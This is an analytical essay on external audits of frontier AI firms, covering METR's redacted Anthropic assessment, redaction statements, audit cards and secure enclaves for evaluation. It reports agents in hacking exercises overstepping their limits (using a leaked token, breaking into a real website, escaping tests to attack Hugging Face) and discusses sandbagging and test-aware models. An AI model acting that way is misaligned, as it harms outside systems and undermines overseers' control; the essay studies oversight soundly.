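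Employees also need to know what they are allowed to say. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

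The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, and gave him no further details. He described that communication as part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI possible to monitor, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

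OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while trying to help an evaluator. Other employees have learned that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them attributes it to how he talked to METR. Careful employees may now tell evaluators less, whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI could reassure them, beyond any protection from whistleblower law, by stating in writing what they may tell an evaluator without asking first.

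### How much confidence does each level of access support?

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, so that readers know how far they can trust an audit. These levels apply to claims about a whole company, including its staff, computing hardware and decisions. The separate access levels, AL1 to AL3, cover tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Level | Access | What auditors can detect | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
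|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Typically a few weeks. Black-box access to several versions, with word probabilities and chain of thought; some documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documentation | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
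| AAL-2: moderate | Months. Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across departments | Carelessness; favourable results that the company cherry-picked; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3: high | Years. White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine any decision and interview all relevant staff | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
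| AAL-4: very high | Continuous. Several independent teams, inspections at short notice, and checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the company deploys, but they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

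Real investigations don't fit neatly into these levels. The Hugging Face team had less time than AAL-1 calls for, but its transcripts and interviews were closer to AAL-2. Its findings about the attack are strong, but they support only limited conclusions about OpenAI as a whole. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic looks more like AAL-2, but its November assessment is so heavily redacted that readers can't easily judge this.

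The levels also rest largely on expert judgement. A useful test of them would be to plant an error in a company's records and see which auditors find it, much as researchers have done with hidden goals in models.

Brundage and colleagues mostly reserve checks for missing information, such as random sampling of logs, for the highest assurance levels. The Hugging Face case suggests that evaluators could do these checks at much lower levels. Three people on a short visit traced 100 random messages and discovered that they had less than a third of the relevant activity. A company could allow a check like this in an AAL-1 audit with little extra work, as long as the evaluators choose the sample.

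## What is lost when a company redacts an evaluator's report?

Evaluators who can pick their own sample of a company's records can discover that something is missing, but readers of the published report can't, because they see only what the company lets the evaluators print. The gap between what evaluators and readers could see was unusually wide in METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR called its access to internal data unprecedented, but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

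### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The assessment dealt with the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely. In May, METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking this possibility. If each model helps build the next one faster, the acceleration could compound.

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

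Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade, and may not carry over to messier work. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's older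 scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Even this evidence depended on inside access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of unreleased models, which Anthropic allowed METR to publish, make that reading much harder to defend.

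METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure of this. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### What METR could not discuss

METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not describe. The last column below lists the items it could not describe, as Bot Mutiny reports them. These items match the questions only approximately.

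| Question | What METR published | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI trend and an overall estimate of about twice the earlier pace | Key intermediate measures |
| Why? | A guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning how quickly the training methods are getting better |
| Could it speed up further? | METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, and staff described "signs of life" in more autonomous research | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts |

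Readers of the redacted report can see some of the weakest evidence but not the key intermediate measures. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji to vote on how much the most capable internal model sped up their work, and the average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it is a poor measure of how fast the company can produce a better model.

METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is only slightly narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 that the published benchmark data allow, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have made METR much surer of the pace. It may have mattered more for judging what caused the acceleration and what happens next, but the public has almost nothing to check on those questions.

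Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. METR's own team did not fully agree. A second team with the same files might have settled on 1.5 or 2.5, and readers could not judge which team had reasoned better.

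Experts' forecasts on this subject have also been fairly inaccurate. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR changed its mind when it saw the data. These inaccurate forecasts are a good reason to want the data as well as the judgement of whoever saw it.

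### Does Anthropic's reason hold up?

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the missing details had commercial value and could help competitors speed up, Brinsa reports.

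Protecting commercial secrets is a serious reason to redact a report. If the full report showed that one stage of training had become four times as productive, and named the measure that revealed it, competitors would know where to assign their engineers. By Anthropic's own account, this would be bad for safety as well as for business, because its chief executive wants the whole industry to slow down.

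Anthropic does not seem to have used its redaction right mainly to avoid embarrassment. It let METR report that AI development at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, while the company's chief executive was calling for restraint and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also let METR criticise Anthropic's risk report.

Nearly any detailed fact about what is speeding up Anthropic's research could help somebody else speed up theirs, so a company could use competitive harm to justify redacting almost all such facts. A useful test would have to weigh how much a competitor gains from a fact against how much the public loses without it. For instance, an exact estimate of algorithmic progress might be valuable to a competitor, while a rough range would reveal much less and still let outsiders check whether METR's conclusion followed.

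Anthropic has accepted this kind of compromise before. In October 2025, METR reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its work. Anthropic wanted to remove the evidence it had used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between models. METR recommended summarizing it instead, and the final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details of how two of the models differed. The estimate itself stayed secret, which METR thought was appropriate.

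For that review, Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of the redactions, whether the public reasons for them were sound, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions small and, on balance, justified. In November 2026, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, according to Brinsa, and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

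Under the approach Anthropic described in October 2026, the public's reliance on evaluators is partly deliberate. Because the company can't publish everything, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". It says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. An evaluator can then tell the public what a secret implies without revealing it. But when the company redacts most of the best evidence, the public is left with the conclusions and understands much less than the evaluator does.

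Cotra gives three reasons for closing that wider gap too. Companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, since sharing it privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publication also lets scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain much less from going fast, join the argument, and it helps readers tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one. The first reason applies poorly to evidence about acceleration, because a competitor could use that evidence to go faster. The other two apply in full, and neither requires publishing instructions a competitor could follow.

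### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its companion review, METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August, a comparison few readers get to see.

In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

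This factor of two is different from the one in METR's assessment. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do without AI, as Benzinga (2026) explains, while METR compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress. The two factors could differ if, for example, Anthropic hired many more researchers.

Anthropic's public sentence correctly placed the central estimate below a factor of 2, and Anthropic told readers that it had become less confident because its most concrete tests were no longer showing improvements. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily picture 1.4. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that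 the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The wording matters because acceleration has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November assessment, Cotra wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold also seemed to have been crossed. Someone who read only the public August report would have had much less reason to ask whether these thresholds had been crossed.

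Anthropic could have redacted the private wording and chose not to. Without that choice, no outsider would have known that the two versions differed.

### How much can silent removal mislead?

In an invented example, an evaluator tests 1,000 models, 200 of which have a serious problem. It detects the problem in 160 of those, misses it in 40, and raises no false alarms about the other 800. A report is "clean" if readers see no problem in it.

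| What the company silently removes | Faulty models with a clean report | Sound models with a clean report | Chance of a serious problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 800 | 5% |
| Half of the findings | 120 | 800 | 13% |
| All of the findings | 200 | 800 | 20% |

More generally, if the company removes a share *r* of the findings, the chance of a problem after a clean report is 0.2(0.2 + 0.8*r*) ÷ [0.2(0.2 + 0.8*r*) + 0.8]. When *r* is 1, this equals the 20% that readers would assume without an evaluation, so the public learns nothing from the report even though the evaluator did good work.

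Readers who don't know about the removals are worse off than the table suggests, because they will go on believing the figure is 5% when it is really 13% or 20%. If readers suspect removals, they will discount every clean report, including those from companies that removed nothing. Honest companies would therefore benefit from a rule that makes removals visible.

A redaction statement does this by separating the clean reports into those the evaluator flags as missing something important and those it doesn't. Suppose the company removes half of the findings, as before, and also removes important but innocent trade secrets from 30% of the reports in which the evaluator found no problem. The evaluator flags both kinds of removal.

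| What readers see | Reports | Models with a serious problem | Chance of a serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem reported, no flag | 588 | 28 | 5% |
| No problem reported, but a flag | 332 | 92 | 28% |
| A problem reported | 80 | 80 | 100% |

A clean report without a flag is now as reassuring as it would be if companies never redacted anything, but a flagged one is more worrying than no report. Most flagged models are still sound, so a flag is a reason to ask questions, not proof that the company is hiding something.

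The statement stops helping if the company removes something important from every report. All 920 reports without a visible problem would then carry a flag, and the chance of a problem would be 13% again. This could happen without bad faith if evaluators' work increasingly involves trade secrets. The best remedy is for the evaluator to describe the kind of evidence it had to leave out, as METR did in its table, so readers can tell a routine flag from a troubling one.

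Anthropic removed evidence in November, but METR could still share its highest-level conclusions. In the example, all 160 findings would still be reported. Outsiders would lose the chance to use the evidence to catch the 40 faulty models that the evaluator missed. If they would have caught half of those, publishing the evidence would cut the remaining risk from about 5% to about 2%. Nobody knows what proportion outsiders would really catch, but it is unlikely to be zero when the evaluators themselves disagree about what the evidence means.

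### When a redaction changes little

METR has reported several times that redactions did not affect its conclusions. Sato listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 evaluation: details of the assurance checklist that OpenAI completed, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions. The list makes his claim plausible, because a longer extract usually supports a point that a shorter one has already made.

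In the October 2025 review, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred. The redactions covered how the company filtered its training data and trained its models, how the models differed between generations, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed that the marks were accurate. Readers could therefore see which parts of the argument were complete and which to treat with caution, without learning what had been removed.

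Redactions also matter less when the public can check the conclusion in some other way. When METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage, it said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Users were in effect testing the same claim. People outside Anthropic can't observe how quickly its research is moving, so they had no similar way to make up for the evidence redacted from the November assessment.

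### When a redaction statement fails

A redaction statement depends on the evaluator's opinion of what is important. In its report on four companies in early 2026, METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not flag these removals. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

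Ten redactions may each be minor but together leave a much blander report. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing the number of redactions and how many it objected to, neither of which would help a competitor.

The statement may also not cover evidence that the company never put in its document. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But the risk report relied heavily on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. A reader who looked only for redactions might have thought the document complete.

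A company can also stop the work before there is anything to redact. Partway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed the change, which was all it could do, but a statement covering only redactions would have left it out.

Finally, METR found some of the November redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A description such as "details of bottlenecks" could refer to a minor technical point or to the main reason to expect faster progress next year. An evaluator can't fix this without someone else who is allowed to read the full version.

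### Who else could read the full report?

The British parliamentary committee that asked for the full report was trying to become that reader. Anthropic's refusal of the first request was consistent with its stated reason, since a document handed over without conditions might reach other developers. On December 4 the committee asked for a confidential copy, which is harder to refuse on those grounds because a parliamentary committee does not train AI models. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, but it could let members read the report in a supervised room without taking copies.

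Confidential reading would restore only part of what the public has lost. Committee members could check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and report the answer to Parliament. They would need technical help to judge evidence that METR's own staff interpret in different ways, and outside scientists would still have to trust someone else's reading. Even so, a second independent reading would be better than METR's alone, and the committee, unlike METR, would not depend on Anthropic for its next evaluation.

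Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but he accepts them if there would have been no assessment without them. That is a fair view of a voluntary arrangement, and it is also why he wants a body with the power to demand the redacted material. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Audit cards

Readers need to know both what a company removed from a report and the conditions under which the evaluators worked. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed that evaluators publish these conditions in a standard form with six headings. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

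METR disclosed most of this for its November assessment, though not on a card. Put under the six headings, it would look roughly like this:

| Heading | METR's assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | A nonprofit that took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. |
| Evaluation scope | Whether Anthropic's capabilities are growing faster, and how much of the change is due to AI. Anthropic dropped a planned check of its computing power. |
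| Methodology | About fifteen interviews and analysis of internal data, with no direct testing of unreleased models. |
| Resource access | Eleven weeks for staff equal to two and a half full-time people. Anthropic could decline requests. |
| Process integrity | METR controlled its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. |
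| Review mechanisms | A colleague without the conflict reviewed the work of the team member who had received the job offer. |

The card contains no trade secrets and takes less than a minute to read. It would be most useful for comparing reports. METR's October 2025 review and November 2026 assessment about Anthropic both relied partly on evidence that the public can't see. Comparing their cards would immediately show that Anthropic made small, marked redactions in the first case and removed most of the key evidence in the second.

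An evaluator still fills in the card, and METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator may therefore play down what a company withheld, but specific entries would make that harder. The number of requests Anthropic declined, and their subjects, would be more useful than "Anthropic could decline requests", and a company would struggle to explain how that number could help a competitor.

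## Can secure enclaves give deeper access without exposing secrets?

Companies restrict what evaluators may see partly because they fear leaks. They would have less reason to do so if evaluators could study a model's internals without being able to copy them. A secure enclave, which is a hardware-protected computing environment whose operator cannot read its contents, might allow this. It can also produce proof of what code it ran. Its value depends on how likely leaks are and how much of an evaluator's work can be done inside it.

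### What can go wrong with wider access?

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, ran three workshops on this question in late 2025. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on those workshops and on interviews to produce a matrix of access and risk. They consulted 39 experts in all, and Google funded the work. This is the part of the matrix that matters most here:

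| What the evaluator can reach | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from its methods | Tampering with it | Getting past its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Weights and activations, to read | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Weights and safeguards, to change | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| System settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium |
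| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test material and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | Medium | – |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely. For example, the matrix rates access to prompts and outputs "high" for getting past safeguards, but every paying customer already has that access. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. None of their real examples involves an evaluator leaking the secrets of a closed model.

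The closest case to such a leak came in 2023, when Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model's weights to approved outside researchers and the full weights appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The case is a good reason not to send out copies, but it is a weak argument against white-box access, because an evaluator who works on the company's own computers never holds a copy.

People do steal methods. American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its models. He was an insider, but an embedded evaluator who reads similar documents could do the same.

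A rival can also copy a model by distillation, training a new model on the old one's outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's ordinary service. An evaluator adds to this risk mainly by receiving the full chain of thought or word probabilities, which give a copier more to learn from. But copying takes many queries, which a company can watch for.

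The evidence on hazardous test material is thinner. Hurel and colleagues' closest example is a contractor that left guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's AI in a folder anyone could open, though there was no sign that anyone misused it. The same mistake with a list of working attacks on a model's safeguards would be much worse, and the theft of METR's access key shows that attackers are interested in evaluators.

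The evidence of leaks is strong for insiders and rivals but weak for evaluators. This is only partly reassuring, because few evaluators have had deep access for long, so there have been few chances for leaks.

### When the model leaves the test

The models caused the best-documented accidents in evaluators' own environments, a kind of risk the RUSI report mostly sets aside. OpenAI (2026) described two sets of these accidents on August 4.

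Britain's AI Security Institute started a hacking exercise on July 25 in which agents had to break into three simulated networks. It switched off the models' hacking filters and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet. The institute later found 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the exercise. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another company.

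In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that the other company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. That set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour.

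The second set happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise, then found and used login details. Irregular paused the tests and informed the affected parties. On October 1, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

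OpenAI reported no loss of its own secrets in either case. The accidents justify tighter rules on internet access and disabled filters, which OpenAI promised to review. They do not justify withholding the chain of thought, which could help evaluators notice such behaviour sooner. Keeping the tests in-house would not have removed the danger either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own tests.

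### How an enclave works

The owner of a computer can cheat the people who use it by reading their data, or by running a different program from the one promised and sending back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave makes both very difficult. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key that software can't read. Secrets built into the chip at the factory also let it sign a statement of which software it is running, and anyone can check the signature using certificates the manufacturer publishes.

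Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about pathogens and wants to put them to a company's secret model. With PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, the test would go like this:

1. The company and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. Renting it brings only one privilege, the ability to switch it off.
2. As each layer of software loads, the system takes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the fingerprints. This is attestation. Both sides check that the signature is genuine and recent, and that the fingerprints match software they trust.
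3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can share a mock version of its material, with the right structure and invented contents, for the other to practise on.
4. Each side sends its real material and code into the enclave over an encrypted connection. Each reviews the code that the other wants to run, and nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave puts the questions to the model and sends the agreed results to whichever side the parties have chosen. Then it shuts down.

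Attestation is useful only to the extent that the evaluator knows what the software does. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has swapped the program, but the program might still send the questions to the company. The best safeguard is public source code that produces the same fingerprint whenever anyone rebuilds it.

The code that runs a frontier model also contains trade secrets, which a code review could expose. Trask and colleagues propose letting a company black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions perform basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and cannot send data out of the enclave. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, even without knowing exactly what it does. An evaluator can black out its own methods in the same way.

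### Why do evaluators want secrecy too?

Evaluators who test a model through the company's ordinary service show the company their questions. If those questions end up in training data, the next model may score well because it was trained on the answers. This often happens by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. A company can promise not to keep the questions, but the evaluator has to trust both its honesty and its record-keeping.

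*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a dishonest developer who knew the test questions could train its model to underperform on those tasks, or to behave safely only on them. A dangerous model would then pass, and repeating the same questions wouldn't expose it. Even so, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that most ways of arranging outside tests protect the company's privacy better than the evaluator's.

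Secrecy also has drawbacks for the company. If it can't see the questions or answers, it can't point out a faulty question or fix the specific weakness the test exposed. An evaluator could solve most of this problem by sharing a sample of the questions after the test and not using them again.

### What the trials tested

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial of this idea with a graphics chip and two organisations, which OpenMined ran in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old and small public model, in place of its own. The institute hosted five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, in place of secret questions.

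Each side could inspect mock versions of the other's material and approve the code without seeing the real material, although the researcher could see the model's full architecture. Only the researcher who started the test received the results. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on what to run took nearly all the rest.

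OpenMined later said that the trial had missed the main milestone because neither side had anything at risk. The nonprofit's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two tests reached that milestone in August 2026, both on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing group AVERI used unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry body that maintains AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these questions, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers.

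This was real progress, because two organisations trusted the system with things they wanted to protect. But the protection for the evaluators was weaker than the theory promises, as Trask and colleagues disclose:

- Google's code relied on proprietary components that the team couldn't replace in time, so nobody outside could inspect all of it or hold it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
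- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The enclave also ran on Google's cloud. An enclave normally protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. Here the evaluators were hiding their questions from Google, which also owned the model and checked the attestation. They were probably still safer than with a promise not to keep logs, since Google would have had to subvert its own security on purpose. Using a different cloud provider and an independent verifier would make the next trial much more convincing.

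The trials also gave evaluators only black-box access to the model. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), presents the method mainly as a way to stop models from seeing test questions in advance, and suggests it for cybersecurity tests and government bodies. So the August trials are good evidence that enclaves can protect an evaluator's secrets, but they don't show whether companies will let evaluators look inside a closed model this way.

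### Looking inside without taking the model out

Evaluators want white-box access partly to counter a model's suspicions of being tested that it doesn't write down, as Apollo Research (2026) argues. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal, describes how an enclave could provide something close to white-box access. The evaluator would work through a standard interface that returns useful signals about the model's internal calculations but never the weights. A second set of controls would govern everything that leaves the enclave and limit how much anyone could extract. The proposal offers three ways to host the system, each dividing trust differently between the parties.

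Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a system of this kind. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, evaluators could do four things with it:

- copy out activations
- alter them, to see how the model's behaviour changes
- trace which specialised parts of the model handle each input
- measure how strongly each piece of an input affects the result

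An enclave can limit leaks by capping how much data it releases. In a hypothetical case, a model has 744 billion parameters stored at one byte each, and the enclave releases at most one megabyte of results a day. A thief who used the whole allowance to smuggle out the weights would need about 2,000 years. The evaluator may need to take out very little data. Activations from a single layer could easily take up 16 megabytes for one long answer, or 48 gigabytes for 3,000 answers. But if the evaluator trains and runs a lie-detecting probe inside the enclave and takes out only one score per answer, 3,000 scores fit into about 12 kilobytes.

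A limit on the size of the results protects a company's methods far less well than its weights, because one short sentence can reveal how many layers a model has or that the company trained it with an unusual technique. Somebody therefore has to judge what the results reveal, as well as how large they are. If the company does the judging, it in effect has a right to redact the results. Agreeing on a fixed list of permitted outputs before the test would leave the company less room to remove a bad result.

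Pour Demain tested part of its design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, using eight of Nvidia's H200 chips and a British government tool for reading activations. Running the model in the enclave with this tool took 33 to 38% longer than running it with the tool and no enclave. For ordinary use of a model, the penalty is about 5 to 7%. (McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave software and would like to sell more of it.)

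The difference comes from how the chips communicate. Normally the main processor records the hundreds of instructions needed to produce each word fragment and has the graphics chip replay the recording. The tool can't read activations from a recording, so the processor has to send the instructions one by one, and the enclave encrypts that traffic. Most of the delay would occur even without an enclave. In one set of timings, reading activations took about 3.5 times as long as ordinary use without an enclave, and 4.9 times as long with one. The extra delay probably wouldn't stop an evaluator who could otherwise do white-box testing.

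GLM-5.1's weights are public, so again, no secrets were at risk. The 2026 proposal describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for use, but its interface for reading the model's internals still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) found that academics agree secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, but that companies have put less in place than is possible.

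### Proving which model gave the answer

An enclave can also sign a statement recording a question, the answer, and the fingerprint of the model that gave it. Checking the signature would let an auditor detect the swapped answers that black-box auditors could not detect in Goyal and colleagues' experiment.

Such proof would also help when a company gives evaluators an early version of a model and releases a different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit in an enclave and publishing the signed results in a public registry, where users can check that the model they are using is the one that passed. A prototype on Amazon's enclaves gave the expected test results at 2.2 times the usual cost. The flexible-hardware proposal would also let a company prove that it had run certain tests at regular intervals during training.

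A zero-knowledge proof is a purely mathematical alternative, so it doesn't require anyone to trust a chip. It shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. But Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that it slows a model down by several orders of magnitude. At 1,000 times slower, a ten-second answer would take nearly three hours.

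Checking a random sample takes much less computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, suggests in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* that a company commit to its records in advance, so that it can't alter them later, and that inspectors recompute a few at random on isolated machines. If the company had falsified 1% of its answers, recomputing 300 answers chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one false one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

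None of these proofs shows that a model's answer is honest. If a model deliberately fails a hacking test in an enclave, the proof will still verify the result as genuine. Evaluators can use the proofs to rule out cheating by the company, but they still have to catch cheating by the model, which is harder.

### What stays outside the enclave

Evaluators do much of their best work by following up surprises, and an enclave that runs only approved code slows this down. In the 2024 trial, one simple test took about 27 minutes of discussion. At that rate, an evaluator who changed approach 40 times would spend about 18 hours getting permission. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now legal agreements and code review rather than hardware speed. The company can also learn from each request what the evaluator suspects, unless the evaluator blacks out the revealing parts. Approving a broad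 set of tools once, such as "train any probe on any layer and return its scores", would give evaluators more freedom than approving each experiment.

*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes another way to allow some exploration. An open-source language model runs inside an enclave and carries out agreed commands on a company's private data. It could search thousands of incident logs that the company would never let a person read. But a model can misread records, as one did in the Hugging Face investigation. An evaluator who can't see the original records would have to trust the model or test it by planting known errors in the data.

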